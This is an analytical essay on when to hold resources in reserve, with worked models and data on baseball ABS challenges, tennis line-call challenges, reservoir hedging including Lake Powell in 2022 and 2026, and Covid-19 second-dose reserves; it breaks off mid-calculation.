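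Lowe won his challenge, but it was probably a poor decision. Given how imprecisely batters judge pitches, challenging is the right choice under the model for only 0.8% of the impressions he might have had of that pitch, compared with 95.2% for Marte's. Lowe may have had an unusually clear view, but his success alone doesn't show whether he did.

### Why the bar falls as the game goes on

L depends on the time left. Suppose, for example, that challenging each remaining close call gives a team an even chance of gaining 0.2 runs. With one call ahead, a single challenge is worth 0.1 runs. With two ahead, the team gains 0.1 runs on average from the first and has an even chance of keeping its challenge for the second, so the challenge is worth 0.15. The table gives L for a team with one or two challenges left, and the chance of success it would need to justify challenging a call worth 0.10 runs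 now.

| Similar calls to come | L with one left | Chance needed | L with two left | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any | 0 | any |
| 1 | 0.10 | 50% | 0 | any |
| 2 | 0.15 | 60% | 0.05 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.175 | 64% | 0.10 | 50% |
| Very many | 0.20 | 67% | 0.20 | 67% |

The value of a challenge levels off at 0.2 because a challenge with an even chance of success corrects, on average, one call before it fails. Losing the last challenge hurts a team more than losing one of two, because a team with one left misses a later correction only if that challenge also fails.

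For a home batter with nobody out in the first inning, Pipping-Gamón and colleagues find that a challenge that would gain 0.10 runs is worth making if its chance of success is at least about 47% with two challenges left, or 61% with one left. These figures imply that the first challenge a team loses is worth about 0.09 runs and the second about 0.16, roughly what the simple example gives with two or three calls ahead. As the innings pass, fewer calls remain on which a team could use a saved challenge, so L and the break-even probability both fall. On the last call of a game, a player should challenge if there is any chance of success. A team also has no reason to save its last challenge for extra innings, because a team with none left gets a new one.

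Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation*, on the league's statistics site, gives a simpler formula for the break-even probability, 0.2/(0.2 + G), which sets the loss from a failed challenge at 0.2 runs in every inning. That would be about right if a team were sure to keep using the challenge until it failed. At the 2026 success rate of 54%, a challenge corrects an average of 1.2 calls before it fails, and each correction is worth about 0.18 runs, for a total of about 0.2 runs.

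Many challenges go unused, however, so 0.2 is higher than the model's estimate of L even for a team with one challenge left in the first inning. For a 0.10-run call, the league's formula requires 67% confidence in every inning from the first to the ninth. It leads to the same decision as the model on Marte's pitch (20% confidence required) and Lowe's (86%), but it is too strict for calls of moderate value, especially late in a game.

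### Testing the policy on the second half of the season

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues built their policy from 1,442 games played before the mid-season break in July and tested it, unchanged, on 983 games played afterwards. In the test games, players challenged 4,516 of the 143,126 pitches that a team could have challenged under the rules.

The policy requires an estimate of how well players judge pitches. The researchers looked at calls within three inches of the edge of the zone and measured how quickly the chance of a challenge rose as the umpire's error grew, allowing for the count, the inning, the score and other circumstances. From this they estimated players' typical error at 2.9 inches for batters, about the width of a baseball, and 1.8 inches for pitchers and catchers. To find L, they worked backwards through the game using pitch sequences from the first 1,442 games, with a single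 pool of challenges shared between batting and fielding.

They then replayed the test games pitch by pitch. At each call they calculated the probability that a player following the policy would challenge, and the probabilities that the team had zero, one or two challenges left. The hindsight optimum is the result for a player with perfect eyesight, who challenges every wrong call and never loses a challenge.

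| Per game, both teams together | Players | Policy | Perfect eyesight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs recovered by batters | 0.181 | 0.243 | 0.700 |
| Runs recovered by pitchers and catchers | 0.271 | 0.293 | 0.648 |
| Total runs recovered | 0.452 | 0.536 | 1.347 |
| Challenges | 4.59 | 6.14 | |
| Share overturned | 54.7% | 43.8% | 100% |

The policy recovers 0.084 more runs per game than the players did (95% interval 0.065 to 0.103), an improvement of 18.5%. Nearly three quarters of the gain comes from batters. One team would gain about seven runs over a 162-game season, which is less than one win by the usual rule of thumb of ten runs to a win.

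Better decisions would close only about a tenth of the gap between the players' results and the best possible in hindsight. The rest comes from the limits of eyesight, which a cutoff rule can't correct.

The replay holds the recorded pitches fixed, but in a real game an overturned call changes the pitches that follow, so the 0.084 runs are not a forecast of final scores. The model also assumes that players' errors follow a bell curve, with one spread for all batters and another for all pitchers and catchers, though some players surely see better than others. The interval reflects variation between games, but not uncertainty about the model. Runs are also an imperfect measure of success, because a run matters less to a team losing by ten than to one in a tied game.

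### Why the success rate misleads

Players who followed the policy would win a smaller share of their challenges but recover more runs. Per game, they would win about 2.7 challenges instead of 2.5 and lose about 3.4 instead of 2.1. Each challenge they won would also be worth more, at 0.199 runs instead of 0.180, and this higher value accounts for about three fifths of the extra runs.

The success rate leaves out the calls that players let stand, and it counts every correction equally. Five successful challenges like Lowe's would recover 0.16 runs in total, less than the 0.25 runs that a single challenge by Marte would have been worth on average, even though he would probably have lost it. *Are players challenging enough ABS calls?*, an April 2026 article on the league's website, also notes that a player can win every challenge by contesting only the most obvious mistakes. It cites Tom Tango,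 the league's senior data scientist, who puts the average value of an overturned call at 0.08 runs with the bases empty and 0.60 with the bases loaded.

According to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026), J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia had the highest success rate among catchers with at least 75 challenges, at 81%. William Contreras of Milwaukee won only 57% of his, but he challenged 185 times, more than any other catcher, and saved the most runs, an estimated 5.2. Realmuto was not among the six catchers listed as saving the most runs.

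### The first season

Players made 10,557 challenges in baseball's 2026 regular season, or 4.35 per game, and the tracking system overturned 5,686 calls. The Associated Press gives success rates of 59% for catchers, 49% for batters and 40% for pitchers, who seldom challenged.

Players' use of challenges broadly followed the break-even rule. If players demand more certainty when a challenge is worth more to keep, and less when a call is important, their success rate should be higher early in the game, higher with one challenge left than with two, and lower on important calls. Baseball-Reference's figures up to mid-June show all three patterns.

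| Situation | Share overturned |
|---|---|
| First inning, two challenges left | 60% |
| First inning, one left (only 16 challenges) | 81% |
| Ninth inning, two left | 36% |
| Ninth inning, one left | 46% |
| First pitch to a batter | 59% |
| Three balls and two strikes | 38% |
| Bases empty | 55% |
| Bases loaded | 41% |

Players adjust in the right direction, but perhaps not by the right amount. More than a fifth of all challenges came on the first pitch to a batter, when a correction is usually worth least, and 59% of those succeeded, below the 73% that Lowe needed. Players may therefore challenge too often on minor calls and too seldom on important ones. Success rates also show no clear trend with leverage, an index of a moment's importance given the score, inning and runners. They were 51% in the least important situations, 57% in fairly important ones and 47% in the most important.

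The average number of challenges per game rose from 3.76 in March to 4.55 in the first half of June and 4.59 after the July break. The success rate also rose slightly, from 53% by mid-June to 55% after the break. If teams had only become more willing to challenge, the success rate would have fallen, so players had probably also become better at judging pitches or at choosing which calls to contest.

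TSN, a Canadian sports network, called the early differences in how often teams challenged one of the season's biggest surprises. According to Posnanski's *Introducing ABS Challenge Recaps*, the Minnesota Twins became the most aggressive challengers and in one game contested nine calls and won eight. Jomboy Media reported that Cleveland studied film to learn which situations deserved a challenge and when to hold one back.

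The Associated Press ranks Minnesota fourth in net runs from challenges, at +10.1, and Cleveland last, at −13.4. The ranking is weak evidence for the aggressive approach. A team's total can be negative only if it includes corrections won by opponents, so it also depends on how well opponents challenged and how often umpires erred in the team's favour.

### What tennis players did

Professional tennis began allowing similar challenges in 2006. A player who disagreed with an in-or-out call could ask for a check by Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from several cameras. In most tournaments each player had two challenges per set, kept those that succeeded, and got one more if the set went to a tiebreak, the deciding game played at six games all. Unused challenges did not carry over to the next set.

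For *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (2012), Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues collected the umpires' records of 2,784 challenges from 35 men's tournaments between 2006 and 2008. They use the rule derived earlier, with G and L measured as changes in the player's chance of winning the match. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues adopted their framework.

The umpires' records covered only the points that players challenged, so Abramitzky and colleagues could not see which calls players chose not to challenge. They used the players' success rate to infer how sure players had to be before challenging. A player who challenges only when nearly sure will win most challenges, so a high success rate suggests a strict cutoff, provided that close calls are equally hard to judge throughout a match.

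Tennis players won 38% of the 2,008 challenges in the main sample. The rate was 56% when one player led 40–0 and the point mattered little, and 33% at 40–40. It was 39% in ordinary games and 27% in tiebreaks, where points are important and few remain in the set. In most estimates, success rates were 5 to 15 percentage points lower when players had two challenges left than when they had one, which suggests that they were more careful with their last challenge.

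To calculate how well players did, Abramitzky and colleagues had to know how the success rate depends on the bar, the lowest chance of success at which a player will challenge. They looked at 37 challenges on points that would otherwise have ended the set, when the player had no reason to save a challenge, and found that 11 (about 30%) succeeded. They assumed that players contest every close call in that position, and that as the bar rises, the success rate rises in a straight line from 30% to 100% for a player who challenges only when certain. A player with a bar of 10% would then win about 37% of challenges. This average is well above the bar because it includes calls the player was much surer about.

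On these assumptions, the best policy raises a player's chance of winning a match by 1.60 percentage points. The players' actual challenges raised it by 1.55, or 97% of the possible gain. Players still challenged too little, and their success rate was about six percentage points higher than it would have been under the best policy. If they had challenged as often but without favouring the important points, they would have achieved only 75% of the possible gain.

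The figure is high partly because the problem is easy to do well on. Abramitzky and colleagues note that challenging every close call until no challenges remain would also do quite well. Only about one point in fifty produces a close call. At the average challenged point, about 28 points remain in the set, so a player who loses their last challenge has a 45% chance of facing another close call with no challenge left. That risk is modest compared with the benefit of winning the current point, and it ends with the set.

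Tennis has since largely removed the decision of when to challenge. The men's professional tour adopted live electronic line calling at all its tournaments from 2025, and Wimbledon replaced its line judges the same year. The machine makes every line call, so players have no umpire's call to challenge and no allowance to ration. The Australian and US Opens had already switched, so the French Open was the only one of the four biggest tournaments that still used line judges in 2025. Baseball could also have a machine call every pitch, but the league chose to keep its umpires and limit the number of corrections.

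### Do professionals hold back too much?

Both studies find that players challenge too little. Baseball players captured about 84% of the attainable gain (0.452 of 0.536 runs), compared with 97% in tennis. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the baseball gain is measured in runs and the tennis gain in matches won. The tennis shortfall is also less certain, since it almost disappears when Abramitzky and colleagues assume that players with no reason to save a challenge win 35% of their challenges instead of 30%. Under their other assumptions, tennis players captured at least 89% of the attainable gain.

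The baseball result doesn't depend on that guess, because the researchers could see the calls that players didn't challenge. But it is measured in runs instead of wins, and some of the missed runs would have come in games that were already nearly decided.

Players may challenge too little because they overestimate what a saved challenge is worth, as some laboratory participants do with airline seats, or because they dislike failing in public. Caution that comes from overvaluing saved challenges should disappear by the end of a game or set, when a saved challenge is worth almost nothing, but caution that comes from fear of looking foolish should remain.

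*Are players challenging enough ABS calls?* counted 55 wrong ninth-inning calls that nobody challenged in the first 62 games of 2026. Teams had used up both challenges within nine innings only 22 times in those games, so most had at least one left. This is evidence against hoarding challenges, though some players must not have noticed the mistake, and the count includes calls that hardly mattered.

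Abramitzky and colleagues found other hints that players dislike failing. If a match becomes twice as important, the gain from a successful challenge (G) and the loss from a failed one (L) both double, so the break-even probability stays the same. For the same reason, it should not change from one set to the next. Yet players seemed to challenge more freely in later sets, where more is at stake, though this difference was not statistically significant. Players who were ahead in a match also challenged less than those who were behind. Embarrassment would explain both patterns if a failed challenge is equally embarrassing whatever the stakes, because the embarrassment then matters less as the stakes rise. Commentators do mock bad challenges, and one described a failed challenge by Marat Safin at Wimbledon in 2008 as the worst of all time.

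Baseball's first playoffs with challenges offer a similar comparison. *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that teams challenged more often than in the regular season and that batters had a higher success rate. Higher stakes alone should not have led teams to challenge more, so the increase in challenges fits a fixed penalty for failing. The higher success rate does not, because a lower bar for challenging should have reduced it. Better hitters and a season of practice could explain both increases.

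Baseball players may also be cautious because a lost challenge leaves their teammates with one fewer, whereas a tennis player who loses a challenge harms nobody else. In the eighth inning of the season's opening game, Cal Raleigh of Seattle let a wrongly called third strike stand, with his team one run behind and both challenges unused. He later said he should have challenged, and told reporters that "nobody wants to be selfish". His reluctance didn't last, and he finished the season second among all batters in runs gained from challenges.

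Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that professionals in other sports may fall further short of the best policy because they answer to employers and colleagues. The larger shortfall in baseball fits this explanation, but it could also come from inexperience, since 2026 was the first season under the new rule.

Managers received similar advice in 2014, when baseball let them contest other kinds of umpiring decision by video replay. Brooks and Carleton (2014), in *Challenges and the replay review system*, recommended using a challenge on the first close play of the game, even in the first inning. Craig Stammen, San Diego's manager, said in the first week of the 2026 season that he would like his team to "finish the game with no challenges left". That is a reasonable correction for a cautious team but a poor target in itself, because a team that keeps winning its challenges will often finish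 with both of them.

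## Water held back in reservoirs

A reservoir operator decides how much water to keep, whereas a baseball team only decides whether to challenge a pitch. Rain and melting snow refill the reservoir, but nobody knows in advance by how much. Damage grows faster than the shortage because farms and cities give up their least valuable uses first.

The simplest rule, which engineers call the standard operating policy, is to deliver everything customers ask for while the water lasts and store only what is left over. The alternative, hedging, is to deliver a little less than customers want now to make a severe shortage less likely later. Reservoir management was an early use of dynamic programming, the modern name for Cayley's method of reasoning back from the last decision. In 1955 John Little applied it to a hydroelectric dam, whose operator must weigh generating power now against generating it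 later.

### Balancing this year against later years

Draper and Lund (2004), in *Optimal Hedging and Carryover Storage Value*, reduce the operator's choice to one equation. The operator has an amount A of water available this year, delivers D and stores S, so D + S = A. B(D) is the benefit of the delivery, and C(S) is the carryover value, the benefit the operator expects from the stored water in later years. The operator chooses D and S to maximize B(D) + C(S).

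Moving a small amount of water from storage to customers adds the marginal benefit of delivery, B′(D), and subtracts the marginal carryover value, C′(S). If the first is larger, the operator should deliver more, and if the second is larger, less. At the best split they are equal:

B′(D) = C′(S).

C′(S), the marginal value of capacity, works as a cutoff. The operator should supply every use worth more than C′(S) this year and refuse the rest. The marginal value of water used this year can differ from C′(S) only when the reservoir is empty or full or when customers want no more water.

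Hedging is a mistake if every unit delivered is worth the same, up to full demand. Storing a unit then can't raise its value, and that value is lost if the water evaporates, spills or turns out not to be needed. The operator should therefore meet all current demand before storing any water, which is the standard policy.

### Twelve units and an uncertain inflow

Suppose a reservoir has 12 units of water and customers want 10 a year. Next year's inflow will be 2 or 10 with equal chance, and water left after next year has no value. The damage is half the square of the shortage, so a shortage of 2 causes damage of 2 and a shortage of 6 causes damage of 18. The marginal damage, the extra damage per unit from falling slightly further short, equals the shortage itself.

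Under the standard policy, the operator delivers 10 and keeps 2. If next year is wet, there is plenty of water. If it is dry, customers get 4 and are short by 6, which gives a loss of 18. The expected loss is half of that, or 9.

Now suppose the operator delivers x less than customers want this year. The reserve is 2 + x, and the shortage in a dry year falls to 6 − x. Withholding a little more costs x at the margin this year and saves 6 − x next year if it is dry, which has a probability of one half. The best x therefore satisfies

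x = ½ · (6 − x),

which gives x = 2. The operator should deliver 8 and keep 4. This year's shortage of 2 costs 2, and a dry year brings a shortage of 4, which costs 8 and happens half the time. The expected loss is 6.

An operator who knew next year's inflow would deliver 7 before a dry year, splitting the shortage evenly between the two years, and 10 before a wet one. The average loss under this hindsight optimum is 4.5. The regret is 4.5 under the standard policy and 1.5 under the best one. Hedging turns out to be unnecessary half the time, when customers go short this year and a wet year follows.

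The same calculation gives the best delivery for other amounts of water.

| Water available | Standard policy delivers | Best delivery | Best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 18 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Between 6 and 18 units, the best delivery is 4 + A/3, so customers get one of every three additional units and the reservoir keeps two. With fewer than 6 units, the operator should deliver everything, because current needs are too urgent to hold any back. Draper and Lund call this a two-point hedging rule and show that it is optimal whenever both benefit functions are quadratic. For more complicated functions, they suggest it will often be close to the best rule.

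### Precautionary saving

The reserve of 4 in the example has three parts. Two units would be left even after a full delivery. A third unit is held back to spread the shortage over two years. If next year's inflow were certain to be 6, its average, full delivery now would leave customers 2 units short next year. The operator would do better to leave them 1 unit short in each year, which would make the reserve 3. The fourth unit is held because next year's inflow is uncertain.

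The fourth unit is held back because the inflow is uncertain. Economists call this precautionary saving, and they find that households also save more when their income is less certain, even if the average is the same. The table keeps the average inflow at 6 and varies the spread.

| Next year's inflow (equal chances) | Best reserve |
|---|---|
| Certain to be 6 | 3.0 |
| 5 or 7 | 3.0 |
| 4 or 8 | 3.3 |
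| 2 or 10 | 4.0 |
| 0 or 12 | 4.7 |

A small spread changes nothing. With an inflow of 5 or 7, the dry year is worse than average by as much as the wet year is better, and the two effects cancel. With an inflow of 2 or 10, part of the extra water in the wet year goes beyond what customers want and prevents no damage, while every missing unit in the dry year hurts. A wide spread therefore raises the expected value of stored water. (For the house seller, spread raised the cutoff for a different reason, because the seller could refuse the bad offers.)

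If damage rose with the cube of the shortage, the reserve would be 4.5 with an uncertain inflow of 2 or 10 and still 3 with a certain inflow of 6. If damage were proportional to the shortage, the operator would hold back only the 2 units left after full delivery.

Damage can also grow more slowly than the shortage. An orchard that dies when it gets half its water loses little more if it gets none. In that case, Draper and Lund note, the best policy makes shortages as rare as possible but very deep. They consider this case unusual for large supply systems, where customers have many ways to save water and use the cheapest ones first.

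Some kinds of uncertainty make it better to hold a smaller reserve. Draper and Lund cite a 1977 study by Klemeš in which the best policy gets closer to the standard one as river flows or economic conditions become more uncertain. One possible reason is doubt about whether anyone will need the stored water. If there were an even chance that customers would want no water next year, the best reserve in the example would fall from 4 to 3.2.

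### What makes the reserve smaller

You and Cai (2008), in *Hedging rule for reservoir operations*, extend this kind of analysis to a two-year model with uncertain inflow and evaporation. They derive the amounts of water at which hedging should start and stop, which are 6 and 18 in the example.

Evaporation lowers the return on stored water, but it also deepens the later shortage. In the example, the two effects nearly cancel in deciding how much to store. If a quarter of the reserve evaporated, the best reserve would fall only from 4 to 3.9, although the expected loss would rise from 6 to 8.2.

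The size of the dam can matter more. Suppose the example has a third year with the same demand and inflow prospects as the second. If the dam is large, water kept this year can last through a wet second year and help in the third, so the best reserve rises to 4.5. If the dam holds only 4 units, the reserve stays at 4 because no more would fit. In Draper and Lund's own example, the reservoir is full when customers are getting only 6.7 of the 8 units they want, and all additional water goes to them.

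A reliable refill removes the reason to hedge. If next year's inflow were certain to be 8 or more, the 2 units left after full delivery would be enough. Draper and Lund observe that hedging would never be worthwhile on a river where every drought lasted one period and the next always filled the reservoir, however severe the droughts were. Hedging is useful on rivers where dry years tend to follow one another.

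Forecasts reduce the average reserve and make it better timed.

| Forecast of next year's inflow | Reserve if it predicts a dry year | Reserve if it predicts a wet year | Average reserve | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Right 80% of the time | 4.7 | 3 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Always right | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

### What stored water is worth in California

To apply the rule, an operator needs the carryover value C(S), which can't be observed directly. One method is to guess its shape, run the reservoir through decades of recorded flows, and adjust the guess until the total benefit stops improving. Draper did this for several Californian systems in 2001, using 73 years of records, and found that many different value functions gave nearly the best result. Small errors in the reserve also do little harm in the worked example, where keeping 3 or 5 instead of 4 raises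 the expected loss only from 6 to 6.75.

Khadem, Rougé and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Economic Value of Interannual Reservoir Storage in Water Resource Systems*, applied the method to a model of California's Central Valley with 30 reservoirs, 22 aquifers and 51 groups of users. They divided 72 years of records into single years. They gave the model each year's full inflow, because measurements of the mountain snow in early spring predict the rest of the year fairly well, but they gave it no information about later years. The model also had to include a value for the water left at the end of each year.

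The optimised operation was less cautious than an approximation of historical practice. It reduced the average volume of shortage by 80% and the cost of shortage by 98%. Cost fell more than volume because the remaining shortages cost about a tenth as much per unit. Real operators could not achieve all of these reductions. Models of this type allocate water to its most valuable uses and ignore the rights and contracts that decide who gets it, so part of the gain probably comes from reallocation rather than better timing.

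A later thesis from the University of California, Davis, *The Economic Value of Carryover Storage in California’s Water Supply System*, estimated carryover values for 26 reservoirs. It also found that a wide range of policies were nearly optimal and that the current rules could be improved.

### Lake Powell in 2022

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. Its two main reservoirs are Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, about 300 miles downstream behind Hoover Dam. The Bureau of Reclamation, part of the Interior Department, operates both. A 1922 agreement allocated 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same amount to the Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers one acre to a depth of one foot. According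 to the Interior Department's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, these allocations were based on an estimated average flow of 18 million acre-feet a year, and water use has exceeded inflow in most years since 2000.

If Lake Powell falls below 3,490 feet above sea level, its dam can't generate electricity, and water can leave only through a set of outlet pipes. Engineers are unsure how well these pipes would hold up under long use, and a failure could interrupt supplies to everyone downstream. The damage therefore rises sharply as the lake nears that level, which makes the last water above it very valuable.

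On 3 May 2022 Lake Powell stood at 3,522 feet, its lowest level since it first filled. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation’s drought response actions will boost Lake Powell* (2022) describes two measures that added nearly a million acre-feet of water, raising the lake by about 16 feet. The Bureau kept 480,000 acre-feet in the lake by reducing the year's release from 7.48 million to 7.0 million acre-feet, the first time it had used its authority to change the annual release. It also sent down 500,000 acre-feet from Flaming Gorge, a reservoir on a tributary in Utah and Wyoming.

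The first measure kept water in Lake Powell that would have gone to Lake Mead, and the second moved water from a fuller reservoir to an emptier one. Neither reduced anyone's water use. Lake Mead's rules require cuts when its level is low, so holding water upstream could have triggered deeper cuts. To prevent this, the Interior Department (2022) counted the 480,000 acre-feet as if they were in Lake Mead. This raised the projected level used to set the 2023 cuts from 1,040.78 feet to 1,047.61, which put it in a range where California did not have to give up any water.

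The table below lists users' cuts for 2023, when Arizona lost the most. It also gives the later cuts, from Kevin Moran's *More Dire Colorado River Reservoir Forecasts Reinforce Urgent Need for Action* (Environmental Defense Fund, 2025) and the Interior Department (2026).

| Required cut, in acre-feet (share of normal allotment) | 2023 | 2026 | 2027 and 2028, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 592,000 (21%) | 512,000 (18%) | 760,000 (27%) |
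| California | none | none | 440,000 (10%) |
| Nevada | 25,000 (8%) | 21,000 (7%) | 50,000 (17%) |
| Mexico | 104,000 (7%) | 80,000 (5%) | under separate talks |

### The drought of 2026

In August 2025 the Bureau of Reclamation planned to release 7.48 million acre-feet from Lake Powell between October 2025 and September 2026. From December through April it held back 598,000 acre-feet, intending to release the same amount later in the year. The delay had little downside and gave the Bureau time to see how much snow fell.

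The Bureau of Reclamation's *Spring Runoff Projections for Colorado River Basin Worsen* (2026) reported in February that the forecast inflow to Lake Powell had dropped by about 3 million acre-feet since November, or about 50 feet of lake level. The winter's snowpack was the lowest on record. By April the Bureau was projecting that the lake would fall below 3,490 feet by August.

The Bureau of Reclamation then announced a much larger version of the 2022 measures in *Reclamation Acts to Protect Colorado River System During Historic Drought* (2026). It cut the year's release from Lake Powell to 6.0 million acre-feet, 1.48 million less than planned, and decided to send between 660,000 and 1 million acre-feet downstream from Flaming Gorge by April 2027. It expected these steps to keep Lake Powell at 3,500 feet or higher in April 2027. Without them, the lake was forecast to fall as low as 3,446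 feet, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

The measures would make Lake Mead fall faster, and the Bureau warned that Hoover Dam could lose up to another 40% of its generating capacity. Flaming Gorge would drop from 83% full to about 59%, leaving less water to release in the next emergency. Concentrating water in Lake Powell makes sense if, when the lake is near its threshold, an acre-foot there is worth more than one in either of the other two reservoirs. It does not change the total amount of water. By August, Lake Powell and Lake Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. That is about 20 months of the Lower Basin's normal allotment, and the dams cannot release all of it.

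### The rules for 2027 and 2028

The agreements that have governed the reservoirs since 2007 expire at the end of 2026, and the seven states could not agree on replacements. On 21 August 2026 the Interior Department imposed its own rules, under a ten-year framework that it will usually revise every two years. Its *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) are meant to keep Lake Powell above 3,510 feet, with 3,500 feet as the level to protect.

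| Lake Powell's projected level on 1 October | Annual releases considered (million acre-feet) |
|---|---|
| 3,565 feet or higher | 8.23, then 8.0, then 7.5 |
| 3,540 to 3,565 feet | 8.0, then 7.5, then 7.0 |
| Below 3,540 feet | 7.0, or an amount from 6.0 to 7.0 chosen in April |

In the two upper ranges, the Bureau chooses the largest release that should keep the lake above 3,510 feet all year. Each month until April, it can reduce that release to as little as 6.0 million, or 5.0 million in an emergency. If the lake looks likely to end the year above 3,565 feet, the Bureau releases half of the excess. This is hedging by zones, with a cutoff that adapts to snow measurements. Lake Powell started the new water year in the lowest range, so the Bureau will set the 2027 release in April.

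Official decisions under the guidelines use the median inflow forecast. If falling below 3,490 feet does far more harm than holding back too much water, the reserve should allow for a drier year than the median, just as an airline reserves more than the median number of seats when full-fare passengers are valuable enough. The 20 feet between 3,490 and the target of 3,510 provide some of this protection. They hold roughly a million acre-feet, about a third of the drop in the inflow forecast between November 2025 and February 2026. In another winter like that one, monthly adjustments and upstream reservoirs would have to cover the rest.

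The guidelines also reduce use. The Lower Basin states will get 6.25 million acre-feet a year instead of 7.5 million, and voluntary agreements with water users there should save another 700,000 acre-feet in total by the end of 2028. The main cut is split unevenly among the three states, following their own proposal. If the harm to each state were proportional to its normal allotment times the square of its percentage cut, an equal cut of 16.7% for all three would do about a fifth less harm in total. The argument for spreading a shortage over two years applies equally to spreading it over several users, but the states also bargain over legal rights.

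The Upper Basin states face no mandatory cuts. KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan* reports that the Lower Basin states think the Upper Basin is doing too little to reduce use, and that the Upper Basin states reply that they already live with larger swings in snowfall from year to year.

Water users in the Lower Basin can also save water in Lake Mead for themselves. Most deposits lose 10% at the start, which stays in the lake for everyone, and then 3% a year for evaporation. The evaporation deduction would hardly affect the best reserve in the worked example. The ban on withdrawing savings in any year that begins with Lake Mead below 1,000 feet matters more. It weakens users' reason to save, because they lose access in the deepest droughts, when the water would be worth most to them.

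At the end of September 2026, Lake Powell stood at 3,518 feet and Lake Mead at 1,038 feet (Trapnell 2026, *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record*). Hydroelectric output in the Southwest from April to August was 28% below its ten-year average. In December, six specialists called in the Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) for a radical change in how the river's dams operate. According to Thompson (2026), in *Colorado River Experts*, their recommendations include draining Lake Powell, which would end the need to hold water there to protect the dam's outlets.

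## Covid-19 vaccine doses held for second shots

Unlike reservoir operators, who cannot predict rain, a health authority rolling out a new vaccine expects regular deliveries. The first two Covid-19 vaccines that American regulators authorised, from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, required two doses, three weeks apart for Pfizer's and four for Moderna's. In December 2020, when doses were scarce, governments had to decide how many to hold back for second shots.

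### December 2020 and January 2021

The United States at first held back half of each delivery to ensure that everyone who received a first dose could get a second one on time, even if manufacturing broke down.

Britain instead delayed second doses. On 30 December its vaccination committee, the JCVI, advised giving priority to first doses and extending the interval between doses to as much as 12 weeks. Health officials explained in The BMJ's *Maximising the benefit of the UK covid-19 vaccination programme* that every second dose leaves one fewer for someone who has no protection.

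On 8 January US President-elect Joe Biden's team said it would release nearly all available doses. Alex Azar, the health secretary, at first called the idea shortsighted and potentially unethical, but on 12 January he announced that the government would ship everything it held in reserve. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vaccine reserve Trump administration vowed to release doesn’t exist* (2021), there was almost nothing left to ship. Officials had become confident enough in production to take second doses straight from the manufacturing line. They had stopped stockpiling Pfizer's vaccine at the end of December and had begun shipping the last of Moderna's reserve the weekend before Azar's announcement.

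### What the fixed reserve cost

Ashleigh Tuite of the University of Toronto, Joshua Salomon of Stanford and colleagues compared two plans in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in January 2021. Stanford Health Policy's *An Alternative Dose Distribution Of Tight COVID-19 Vaccine Supply* (2021) describes the design. Both plans assume that 6 million doses arrive each week and that people get their second dose three weeks after the first. The fixed plan reserves half of each delivery for second doses. The flexible plan reserves 10% in each of the first three weeks, 90% in each of the next three, and 50% after that. The table gives the totals in millions.

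| End of week | First doses, fixed | First doses, flexible | Second doses, fixed | Second doses, flexible | In store, fixed | In store, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 16.2 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 15.0 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 9.0 | 16.2 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 15.0 | 17.4 | 9.0 | 6.6 |

The flexible plan never falls behind the fixed plan on first or second doses, and nobody's second dose is late. The fixed plan keeps 9 million doses in storage from week 3 onwards, because each delivery replaces the doses that clinics take out. Nobody needs that stock while deliveries stay steady.

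Tuite and colleagues estimated that the flexible plan would avert 23% to 29% more cases over eight weeks. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If one dose protects 52% of people and two doses protect 95%, the flexible plan provides 27% more weeks of protection.

They also tested a supply failure in which weekly deliveries halve to 3 million from week 4. The flexible plan then averted 27% to 32% more cases than the fixed one. Under the flexible plan, 9 million of the 16.2 million people vaccinated in the first three weeks would get their second dose late, 6.6 million by one week and 2.4 million by two, even if clinics used every delivery for second doses first. Tuite told Treble (2021), in *Why Aren't Governments Reserving Second Doses Of The COVID-19 Vaccine Anymore?*, that the idea began with a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Treble reports that the reserve did better only if the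 first dose protected far less than the trials had indicated and supply also collapsed.

### When a stored dose is worth keeping

A small example shows why both conditions are necessary. A clinic with two patients, Ana and Ben, receives two doses in week 1 and expects two more in week 4. With a reserve, the clinic gives Ana a dose in week 1 and keeps the other for her until week 4. It then uses the new delivery for Ben, who gets his doses in weeks 4 and 7. Without a reserve, both patients get a dose in week 1 and another in week 4.

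Let f be the share of full protection that a first dose gives, and s the share that the second adds. For simplicity, each dose works at once and does not wear off. If the delivery arrives D weeks late, the clinic without a reserve makes Ana wait D weeks for her second dose, so she loses D·s weeks of protection. Ben gets his first dose 3 + D weeks earlier than he would have with a reserve, and his second dose three weeks earlier. He gains (3 + D)·f + 3s. Using both doses at once is therefore better by

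3(f + s) − D(s − f).

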